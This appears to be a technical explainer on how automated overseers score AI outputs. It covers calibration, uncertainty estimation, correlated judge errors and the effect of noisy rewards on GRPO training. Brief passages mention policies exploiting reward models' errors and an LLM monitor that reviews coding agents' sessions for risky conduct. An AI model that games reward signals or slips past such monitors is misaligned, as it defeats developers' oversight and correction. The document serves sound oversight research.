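# Handling uncertain cases in automated oversight: abstention, deferral, down-weighting, partial updates and hedged penalties

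## How overseers score outputs and where the cutoff comes in

Automated oversight is the use of software to check what an AI system produces. Language models write far more text than people can read, both during training and after release, so developers leave most of the checking to programs called *overseers*. An overseer takes an output, such as an answer to a maths question or a reply to a user, and returns a score. The model that produces the outputs is the *policy*, and an output that actually has the fault the overseer is meant to detect is a *violation*. Most pipelines compare the score with a fixed number, the *cutoff*, and treat the result as a yes or no.

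A cutoff usually works near the ends of the scale. The middle often contains an *uncertain band*, a range of scores where the verdict is not reliable enough to act on alone. A yes-or-no pipeline treats outputs in that band the same as clear cases.

### Four kinds of overseer

The simplest overseer is a rule-based checker. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. For code, the checker runs the policy's program against a set of tests. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used both kinds of checker to train a reasoning model. Such a checker normally returns 0 or 1, but that score can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, gives the example of a program that compares strings of characters and so may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", although the two are equal.

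A classifier is a model that developers train on labelled examples and that returns a probability for each label, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

A reward model returns a single number for how good an answer is. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual formula for the probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their scores:

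$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If the first answer scores 1 point higher than the second, it has a 73% chance of being the better one. If it scores 0.1 higher, the chance is 52%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. A reward of 0.7 is therefore neither high nor low by itself, and there is no natural place to set a cutoff on raw rewards.

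The last kind is the language-model judge, a language model (often a general-purpose one) instructed to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Judges can handle questions that have no answer key, such as whether an explanation is clear.

### What developers use the scores for

One use of an overseer's scores is to label training data. To train a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek used a language-model judge to label the better answer in each pair. The judge saw each pair four times, with the two answers in random order. DeepSeek averaged the four judgments and kept only the pairs in which the two answers' scores differed by more than 1, which left 66,000 pairs.

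Overseers' scores are also used to reward the policy during training. For this, DeepSeek combined rule-based checkers for mathematics, code and logic with the helpfulness model for general questions and a safety model it had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. It avoided learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models' errors in large training runs. This is one reason to favour plain verdicts from simple rules.

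Overseers also watch models in use. A classifier can stop a reply while the model is still writing it, or an overseer can flag a case for a person to review later. For example, OpenAI uses a language model to read each session of its internal coding agents after it ends, including the agent's internal reasoning, and send suspicious cases to human reviewers (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

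### Cutoffs and the two kinds of error

For a detector of violations, a *false positive* is a compliant output that the detector flags, and a *false negative* is a violation that it misses. For a checker of correct answers the terms attach differently: a false positive is a wrong answer accepted, and a false negative is a right answer rejected. The two rates can be far apart. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a language-model verifier with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. (One minus both rates gives the index J, which is 0.90 for the first and 0.50 for the second.)

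Raising a detector's cutoff reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Unless the scores perfectly separate violations from acceptable outputs, no cutoff eliminates both errors, so someone has to decide which is worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) started from how often they were willing to interrupt users. They set the cutoff of a classifier for questions about dangerous weapons so that it would flag 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. A cutoff chosen this way controls how often users run into the classifier, but it doesn't indicate how likely an output just above the cutoff is to be a violation.

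The same overseer can also behave very differently on different material. An appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which covers Anthropic's earlier version, reports false positives on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. The MMLU figure alone would be a poor guide to how often a working chemist's questions are wrongly flagged.

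Sometimes people disagree about where the line between safe and unsafe belongs. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of safety classifiers with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on context or on whose rules apply. Users can count controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The table gives the largest model's F1 score on two sets of prompts. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and falls with both false positives and misses.

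| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

All four cells use the same model. Only the treatment of the middle category changes, and which treatment works better depends on the test set.

### Calibration

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the frequency of violations, so that about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 are violations. Suppose two scorers rate the same 200 outputs, which come in two batches of 100. The first batch has 70 violations and the second has 30, and neither scorer can tell the outputs within a batch apart. The calibrated scorer gives every output 0.7 in the first batch and 0.3 in the second, while the overconfident scorer gives 0.95 in the first and 0.05 in the second.

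With a cutoff of 0.5, both scorers flag the first batch and pass the second, so each produces 30 false positives and 30 false negatives. If a developer treats scores between 0.2 and 0.8 as uncertain, the calibrated scorer puts all 200 outputs in that band, which is right because 30% of its verdicts are wrong. The overconfident scorer puts none there. A yes-or-no pipeline can work with poorly calibrated scores if its cutoff is sensible, but any method that treats uncertain cases differently has to identify them first. Confidence is therefore a separate measurement from accuracy or ranking, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes for language-model judges.

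The standard measure is expected calibration error. It sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. The overconfident scorer above has an error of 25 percentage points. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked six language-model judges to state their confidence on pairs of answers with one known to be correct, and the error ran from 7 to 21 points. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, it stayed below 8 because the judges were right more often, which brought their accuracy closer to their high confidence.

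Safety classifiers show the same fault. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that three of the classifiers it tests (Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard) made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Even the two best-calibrated models had average calibration errors above 10 points. With scores like these, few cases fall in the uncertain band, and many doubtful ones get scores at the top of the scale.

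### Training a policy on an overseer's scores

Reinforcement learning makes a policy's high-scoring outputs more probable and its low-scoring outputs less so. A common recipe for language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It runs as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question, and DeepSeek-R1 later used 16.
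2. The overseer scores each answer, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. An update to the policy's parameters raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. Where the overseer scores only whole answers, every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one round of updates can push the policy from the version that wrote the answers.
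5. A penalty, the KL term, grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. The copy is usually the model from the start of training, though DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps.

Write $\bar{r}$ for the average of the group's rewards and $s$ for their standard deviation. The advantage of answer $i$ is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

The subtraction suits reward models well. Their scores have no fixed zero, and any constant added to all of them cancels out.

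Suppose a judge gives four answers to a maths question probabilities of 0.99, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.05 of being correct. The average is 0.51 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The first answer's advantage is (0.99 − 0.51) / 0.33, or about 1.44. The next table gives all four advantages and shows what happens if the pipeline first applies a cutoff of 0.5 and rewards each answer with a 1 or a 0.

| Judge's score | Advantage from the raw score | Reward after the cutoff | Advantage after the cutoff |
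|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +1.44 | 1 | +1 |
| 0.51 | 0.00 | 1 | +1 |
| 0.49 | −0.06 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.05 | −1.38 | 0 | −1 |

### What the cutoff throws away

The judge rates the answers at 0.51 and 0.49 nearly the same, and training on their raw scores would hardly change the policy. After the cutoff, they push it in opposite directions at full strength, and the answer at 0.51 gets the same reward as the one at 0.99.

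Information is also lost when every answer in a group falls on the same side of the cutoff. If the four scores were 0.98, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.55, each answer would get a reward of 1, which equals the group average, so every advantage would be zero. The policy would learn nothing from that prompt, even though the judge had ranked the answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that a group whose answers all get the same reward contributes nothing to the update, even if all of them are wrong.

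This matters if small differences between scores carry real information, and there is decent evidence that they do for language-model judges. A judge that writes "7" on a nine-point scale also assigned some probability to "6" and "8", but most pipelines discard those probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using the most probable grade with using the average of all grades, weighted by probability. The average agreed with human preferences more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. With GPT-4o as the judge, the most probable grades tied on 17% of answer pairs in RewardBench. On those pairs, the average still picked the better answer 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

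Medical statisticians have long had the same argument about splitting measurements such as blood pressure into "high" and "low". *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions*, a set of recommendations for them, cites an analysis of exercise in pregnancy in which splitting body mass index into two categories lost as much information as discarding about a third of the data. But a doctor still has to decide whether to treat a patient, and *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* says that categories are necessary for making decisions but not for statistical analysis.

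Software that guards a live chat must either deliver a reply or hold it back, so it needs a cutoff. A training update can be any size, so a cutoff is less necessary in training. Still, raw scores are not always the better reward. If the judge in the worked example is badly overconfident, the gap between 0.51 and 0.99 may mean much less than it seems to. A policy can learn to exploit a judge's quirks in small steps as well as large ones.

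### Five treatments for the middle

Take an output that a detector gives a 0.55 probability of being a violation, with the cutoff at 0.5. A plain pipeline flags it and applies the full penalty. The alternatives are these:

- *Abstention*: the overseer gives no verdict on the case.
- *Deferral*: the case goes to a second judge, human or machine, whose verdict counts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents another safety classifier, suggests this for lower-confidence prompts and automatic blocking for high-confidence ones.
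- *Down-weighting*: the verdict stands, but the case counts for less in the training loss.
- *Partial update*: the case may change only some of the policy's parameters, or the policy learns from only part of the text or in only one direction.
- *Hedged penalty*: the size of the penalty depends on how probable the violation is, so this output might cost the policy 0.55 of the full amount.

The *pessimistic reward* is similar to the hedged penalty and is lower wherever the reward model's estimate is uncertain. Both apply only to training, as do down-weighting and partial updates. Abstention and deferral also work on a live system, but a developer who chooses abstention there must also decide whether to let through replies the overseer hasn't judged.

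## Why some scores are uncertain, and how the uncertainty is measured

An overseer can score a case 0.5 even when it understands the case perfectly. If a rule forbids insulting replies and half of careful readers find a reply insulting, 0.5 is about right, and a better overseer would give the same score. A judge may also give 0.5 because it can't follow a proof, and a classifier may do so because the text is in a language that barely appeared in its training data. These cases need different remedies even though their scores are the same.

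### Ambiguous cases, missing knowledge and unfamiliar outputs

Careful people sometimes disagree because the case or the rule can be read in more than one way. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes. A task is *ambiguous* if it lacks the context needed to interpret it, and *vague* if it depends on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Suppose a rule forbids helping burglars, and a reply explains how to open a locked door. The earlier conversation may show that the user is locked out of their own flat, so more context can settle the case. Context helps much less when it is unclear whether a joke counts as a stereotype, so the developer has to write a more precise rule.

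For subjective properties such as helpfulness, context and better definitions reduce disagreement but rarely eliminate it, according to the code repository of a follow-up study.

In other cases a right answer exists, but the overseer lacks the knowledge to find it. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, give an example from RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect small differences in content and resist style bias. On the benchmark's hard subset, a leading reward model picked the better answer 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, used as a judge, picked it 78.9% of the time, which shows that the answers contained evidence a stronger judge could use.

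A score can also be uncertain because the output is unlike anything the overseer was trained on. A reward model learns from a limited set of human comparisons, so its score for an answer very different from those is partly a guess, even if the score is extreme. Training a policy tends to make this worse, because the policy's outputs change with each update while the overseer usually stays fixed. Labelled examples of the new kind of output help, and a second judge with broader training can help too.

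Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if more information would reduce it and *aleatoric* if it wouldn't. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that a stronger judge may help where the reward model lacks data, but probably won't add much where people's preferences differ. Which kind of uncertainty it is depends on what the overseer can see. A classifier that reads only the reply can't reduce uncertainty caused by missing context, but that context is easy to supply if the classifier can read the whole chat.

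### What a forced choice hides

Developers usually check a judge against human labels. Several people rate each item, the majority answer becomes the "gold" label, and developers choose the judge that matches the most gold labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can select the wrong judge when items have more than one reasonable answer, because *forced choice* makes each rater pick only one. The paper proposes collecting *response sets* instead, in which raters select every answer they find reasonable.

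An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out a model of how raters arrive at a forced choice:

$$O = F E \theta^*$$

The vector $\theta^*$ gives the share of raters who hold each response set: only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both. The matrix $E$ accounts for errors, where a rater selects a different set from the one they would choose after careful thought. $F$ describes how raters who accept several answers choose among them when they must pick one, and $O$ gives the resulting share of these forced choices that goes to each answer.

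Suppose there are no slips, and raters who accept both answers pick "not toxic" 80% of the time. Two comments might then come out like this:

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Forced choices for "toxic" | Response sets with "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Comment B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The forced choices are the same for both comments. But half the raters of comment A could go either way, while everyone who rated comment B has a firm view. If a platform removes comments that more than half of raters could reasonably call toxic, A should go and B should stay. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without slips, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that it has an option for every possible set. For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option does this, provided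 that raters always use it when both answers seem reasonable. (Qwen's "controversial" label is a close relative.)

This affects the choice of judge because judges have tendencies too. A judge might agree with the raters about which labels are reasonable for every comment, but pick "toxic" whenever both are reasonable. It would then look worse than a judge that is less accurate about which labels are reasonable but shares the raters' tendency to pick "not toxic".

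The earlier version describes a toxicity study in which five commercial language models judge comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with human ratings. The data combine the answers "not toxic" and "hard to say", so nobody knows how likely the raters who gave those answers were to also accept "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues therefore tried several values for that probability and measured how often each judge made the same allow-or-suppress decision as the raters.

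The usual measure, agreement with the majority label, selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet every time. That was the best choice when the assumed probability was 0.2 or lower, but at 0.3 Sonnet matched the raters' decisions on 55% of comments and Mistral Small on 84%. With the probability at zero, one of the response-set measures selected Mistral Small, which matched only 6% of decisions, compared with Sonnet's 61%. A developer who has only forced-choice data is therefore relying on an assumption about the undecided raters, whichever measure they use.

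The published version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The judge chosen by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets, though the abstract gives no average. In an example from the repository, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth by forced choice.

Fixing this needn't take many ratings. According to the repository, rating about 100 items both ways is enough to reconstruct the response sets reasonably well for a whole dataset. In the earlier version's simulations, judges selected using one rating per item on a fully specified task were as good as those selected using three ratings per item on an underspecified one.

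### Token probabilities, repeated runs and ensembles

Good labels show where people disagree, but an overseer has to score new, unlabelled cases. Developers can estimate the overseer's uncertainty about each one in several ways.

The cheapest uses the probability of the verdict token. The input is a single case, and the judge's last step assigns a raw score to each possible next token. If the scores for "yes" and "no" are $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$, the probability of "yes" among the two is

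$$p = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

The method needs only one run of the judge, but the result doesn't distinguish between sources of uncertainty. A probability of 0.5 may mean that people would split evenly or that the judge can't assess the case.

Some newer systems return such probabilities directly. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, tested nine *decision models*, which pick from a list of allowed answers and give a probability for each. When identifying what a caller wanted, a model called JEV was right in 79% of cases overall and in 97% of those where its confidence was at least 0.9. The probabilities were much less useful when the models judged which of two texts was better. Laskar and colleagues measured the chance that a correct verdict had a higher confidence than an incorrect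 one, where 0.5 is no better than luck. For the seven larger decision models, it was 0.69 to 0.92 across the classification tasks. For the three they report on pairwise judging, it was only 0.57 to 0.66. Developers have to check confidence on each task, because confidence that is useful for one kind of question may be nearly useless for another.

The developer can also measure agreement among repeated samples by running the judge several times on the same case, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and counting the verdicts. If 7 of 10 runs return "violation", the estimate is 0.7. This can help with judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the verdict token may have a probability near 1, even if another run would have reached the opposite verdict. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents variation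 between runs across several text-generation tasks.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 0.7, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 10}$, or about 0.14, which is wide compared with most uncertain bands. More runs reduce that error but can't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time. When Laskar and colleagues showed pairs of answers in both orders, GPT-6-Luna-Decisions picked whichever answer came first in 46% of pairs. Many of those verdicts could look reliable if every run used the same order, but swapping the answers shows that they depend on position.

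An *ensemble* uses several different models instead of repeated runs of one. For judges, the output is a vote count or an average score. For reward models, developers typically train several copies from different starting points and take the standard deviation of their scores. They hope the copies will agree where they all learned the same thing from the data and differ elsewhere. In tests by Apollo Research (2026), averaging across models and providers consistently beat running one model many times, and two cheap models together often beat a single run of an expensive one.

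### Why one answer's reward has no clear uncertainty

Training on comparisons causes a problem for ensembles of reward models. Training uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so any quantity $s(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$ could be added to all of a model's rewards for that prompt without changing how well the model fits the training data. Xu and colleagues point out that even infinite data would not determine which of these equally well-fitting models training produces.

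Suppose one reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. Both models score the first answer 1 point higher than the second, but the standard deviation for each answer is 2.5. To avoid mistaking this offset for disagreement about which answer is better, a developer can measure the spread of the differences between the two answers' scores, or first subtract each model's average score for the prompt. The problem wouldn't arise if people had rated single answers on a fixed scale, but Xu and colleagues note that good ratings of that kind are scarcer than comparisons.

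Confidence intervals for single rewards can be computed from comparisons under stronger assumptions. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer. They also require the differences between paired answers to vary in every direction of the feature space. This rules out any feature that depends only on the prompt, and so in effect excludes $s(x)$, because such a feature has the same value for both answers and its difference is always zero. The intervals are valid if the true reward has this form, which is a strong assumption when the features are a language model's internal features.

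### Distance from the training data

Xu and colleagues take the other route and measure uncertainty for pairs. Their reward model reads a prompt with two answers and estimates how much better the first one is. To find out how familiar the pair is, they use a *spectral-normalized Gaussian process* (SNGP), which works as follows:

1. While the network trains, spectral normalization limits how much certain layers can stretch their inputs. This helps the distances between the network's internal representations reflect real differences between texts.
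2. The network turns the prompt and the two answers into a vector $h$. A fixed random matrix $W$ and a fixed random vector $b$ convert it into $D_r$ features, where $\sigma_k^2$ sets their overall size:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_k^2}{D_r}} \cos(Wh + b)$$

3. Learned weights $\beta$ combine the features into a raw score, $g = \phi(h)^\top \beta$. A positive score favours the first answer.
4. After training, one more pass over the $N$ training pairs records which regions of the feature space they cover. Here $q_i$ is the model's predicted probability for pair $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tau$ is a constant:

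$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(1 - q_i)\,\phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

5. For a new pair, the model computes the uncertainty $u$ and divides the raw score by it. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much distance matters:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi(h)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(h)}, \qquad p = \frac{g}{u}$$

Suppose there is a single feature, equal to 1, and $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are also 1. If similar training pairs add 99 to the sum, $\Sigma$ is 1/100 and $u$ is about 1.005. If there are no similar pairs, $\Sigma$ is 1 and $u$ is about 1.41. A raw score of 2 then gives the first answer an 88% chance of being better when there are similar pairs and an 80% chance when there are none. Dividing by $u$ pulls the probability towards 50% but never changes which answer is favoured.

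The main advantage is that $g$ and $u$ carry different information. A raw score near zero with a low $u$ suggests a familiar kind of pair on which human preferences are close, while a high $u$ suggests unfamiliar material, whatever the raw score. The separation isn't perfect, because a model too weak to tell two familiar answers apart would also return a raw score near zero, which looks the same as human disagreement.

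In tests by Xu and colleagues, $u$ behaved as intended. When they sorted the pairs in RewardBench and RM-Bench into ten groups by uncertainty, accuracy tended to fall as uncertainty rose. The average $u$ was also higher on both benchmarks than on HelpSteer2-Preference, the model's training dataset. SNGP needs one model and one run per pair, so it uses much less compute than an ensemble. Xu and colleagues use it to decide which pairs to pass to a stronger judge, a form of deferral.

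### Judges seldom choose "cannot tell"

Two studies from 2026 suggest that most judges use a "cannot tell" option far too rarely, although offering one would be a simpler way to identify unclear cases.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave judges a claim, a set of evidence and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough evidence. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, a panel of three models answered "supported" or "refuted" 18.7% of the time. Four newer judges, tested individually, did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. These figures come from a prompt with long instructions on when to use the "conflicting" label and three worked examples of it. With a neutral prompt that only listed the four labels, the rate for the newer judges rose to 59–64%.

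One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence refuted this for healthy people, with a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel's verdict was "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, so no reasonable uncertain band would have caught the case. A judge's confidence can reflect which side has the better evidence without reflecting whether that evidence is enough to pick a side. Across the dataset, the panel's confidence was fairly well calibrated for choosing between "supported" and "refuted", but none of the confidence cutoffs that Xu tried separated the wrongly decided conflicting claims from the correct verdicts.

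The judges could often detect conflicting evidence when Xu asked them, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two judges with valid results on this test recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had wrongly decided, and reported one in under 12% of those they had decided correctly. A separate question may therefore catch cases that the verdict and its confidence miss. Making judges break down the evidence before giving a verdict worked less well. It reduced errors for three of the four judges, but most of the strongest judge's gain came with a tendency to label one-sided evidence as conflicting. All these rates depend on the dataset's own "conflicting" labels, which Xu began re-checking with human reviewers but didn't finish.

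Retrieving more evidence won't help with the conflicting claims, since the judges already had evidence for both sides. It could help when evidence is missing. The judges overcommitted in those cases too, with the panel giving a definite verdict on 6 of the 35 claims labelled "not enough evidence".

The decision models in Laskar and colleagues' study show the same weakness on a more ordinary task. When a caller's request matched none of the listed intents, the right answer was "no intent". Eight of the nine decision models gave that answer in only 6% to 27% of these cases, while the ninth, Gemini-Decision-1, gave it in 87%. Two general language models gave it in 81% and 85%. Gemini-Decision-1's tendency to abstain may have made it less accurate when a listed intent did apply. It was right in 83% of those cases, compared with 92% for the best decision models. Models can also miss "no intent"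 cases when their confidence is high. Of the 14 errors that JEV made on this task with a confidence of at least 0.9, 12 assigned an intent to a caller whose request matched none.

Xu mentions one possible cause, which the study doesn't test: most training and evaluation gives an honest "don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so models score better on average by guessing. If that is right, adding a "don't know" option to a prompt will do little unless developers also reward models for using it.

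### Judges make the same mistakes

Asking several judges and looking for disagreement avoids relying on any one model's confidence. But agreement is strong evidence only if the judges err independently, and they mostly don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. One hundred people had answered each question, and the majority answer counted as correct.

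Kohli recorded which questions each judge got wrong and computed the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the variance of their average error is $1 + (n - 1)\bar{\rho}$ times what it would be for independent judges. Dividing by this factor gives the number of independent votes that would carry the same statistical information:

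$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\bar{\rho}}$$

The average correlation, $\bar{\rho}$, was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the equivalent number of votes can't exceed $1/\bar{\rho}$, or about 2.6.

This makes unanimous agreement weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of them. That is 90.9% accuracy, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The whole panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other question sets, the best judge scored higher than the panel.

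Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree, so some of these apparent errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. But ambiguity doesn't seem to explain most of the result. When Kohli grouped the questions by how much people disagreed and simulated independent judges within each group, difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. With finer groups, the share rose to 13.5%. The panel was also worth only about two votes on the answer pairs in RewardBench.

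Later papers have applied the measure to different panels. *SynthAVE* (2026) used it on judges that check labels for online shopping. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared open-weight models with frontier models on RewardBench.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, several prompts per model family | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
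| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight judges | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier and open-weight mixed | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The GPT, Claude and Grok judges, from three different companies, were each 91% to 93% accurate, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as would be expected by chance. Using judges from several providers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Mixing strong and weak judges made errors more independent, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges.

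A panel with few effective votes can still be accurate. On RewardBench, the three frontier judges reached 93.3% by majority vote with 1.4 effective votes, while the mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5% with 3.8. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were worth only 2.6 effective votes, but together they beat every individual judge. When the number of effective votes is low, agreement among the judges adds little to what one judge already shows, so a developer who treats unanimous cases as certain will make the uncertain band too narrow.

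Better ways of combining votes might recover some of the lost information. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that in some situations a rule that treats judges as independent keeps making errors however many judges vote, while the error of a rule that models their dependence approaches zero as more judges are added. Practical results are less encouraging so far. Kohli tried two established methods, which closed at most 11% of the gap even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that uses 100 human-labelled examples to choose between plain majority voting and more specialised rules, and it chose plain majority voting on each of eight factuality datasets.

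Weak judges may still be worth keeping if the goal is a calibrated probability. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared full panels with panels of only the most accurate judges on four benchmarks and found that discarding the weaker judges can make the probabilities worse. Calibrating the panel requires a set of labelled cases.

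## What forced yes-or-no verdicts do to training

Any special treatment of uncertain cases has to do better than plain yes-or-no verdicts. These work better than their error rates suggest, because a training run averages over many thousands of verdicts and random mistakes largely cancel out. Most of the evidence comes from checkers that judge whether answers in maths and code are correct, so a false positive here means a wrong answer was accepted.

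### How random errors shrink the signal

Let $r^*$ be the reward a perfect checker would give, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde{r}$ be the verdict of an imperfect checker. Suppose the checker accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho^-$, and nothing else about the answer matters. On average, a wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ and a right answer earns $1 - \rho^-$. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, put both cases into one formula:

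$$E[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^* = \rho^+ + J\,r^*$$

Random errors in a yes-or-no checker shrink the average update but don't change its direction. Suppose the checker passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Wrong answers then earn 0.2 on average and right answers earn 0.9, a gap of 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. In general, the expected reward is a constant plus J times the true reward, where J is this gap and equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant (0.2 here) but leaves the gap unchanged.

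GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors also change. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $\tilde{\sigma}$ that of the verdicts, El Mansouri and colleagues show that errors multiply the gradient by $J\sigma/\tilde{\sigma}$. With the error rates above, this factor is 0.70 for a question the policy gets right half the time, 0.47 for one it gets right 10% of the time and 0.56 for one it gets right 90% of the time, so very hard and very easy questions lose the most signal.

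### Positive, zero and negative J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what these errors do over a whole training run. They follow $p$, the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, and assume large groups and small steps. In the simplest case, with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde{\sigma}}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, $p$ falls towards zero, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. At a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, right and wrong answers get the same average reward and the policy only drifts. If J is negative, wrong answers get more reward on average and the policy gets steadily worse. If the policy never produces a right answer ($p = 1$), nothing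 changes, however good the checker is.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, sampling eight answers per problem. They treated unit test verdicts as correct and flipped some at random. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved at the first attempt after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

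| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change around zero is as sharp as the theory predicts, and even a checker that rejects 70% of right answers helps. But the runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up. It probably doesn't with a KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues switched off. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noisy training with this penalty settles at a lower accuracy, because the errors weaken the reward but not the penalty.

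*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the accuracy gap persisted with much more compute when two small Qwen models were trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. But the extra compute was used to generate more answers per prompt, while the theory's prediction is about more training steps.

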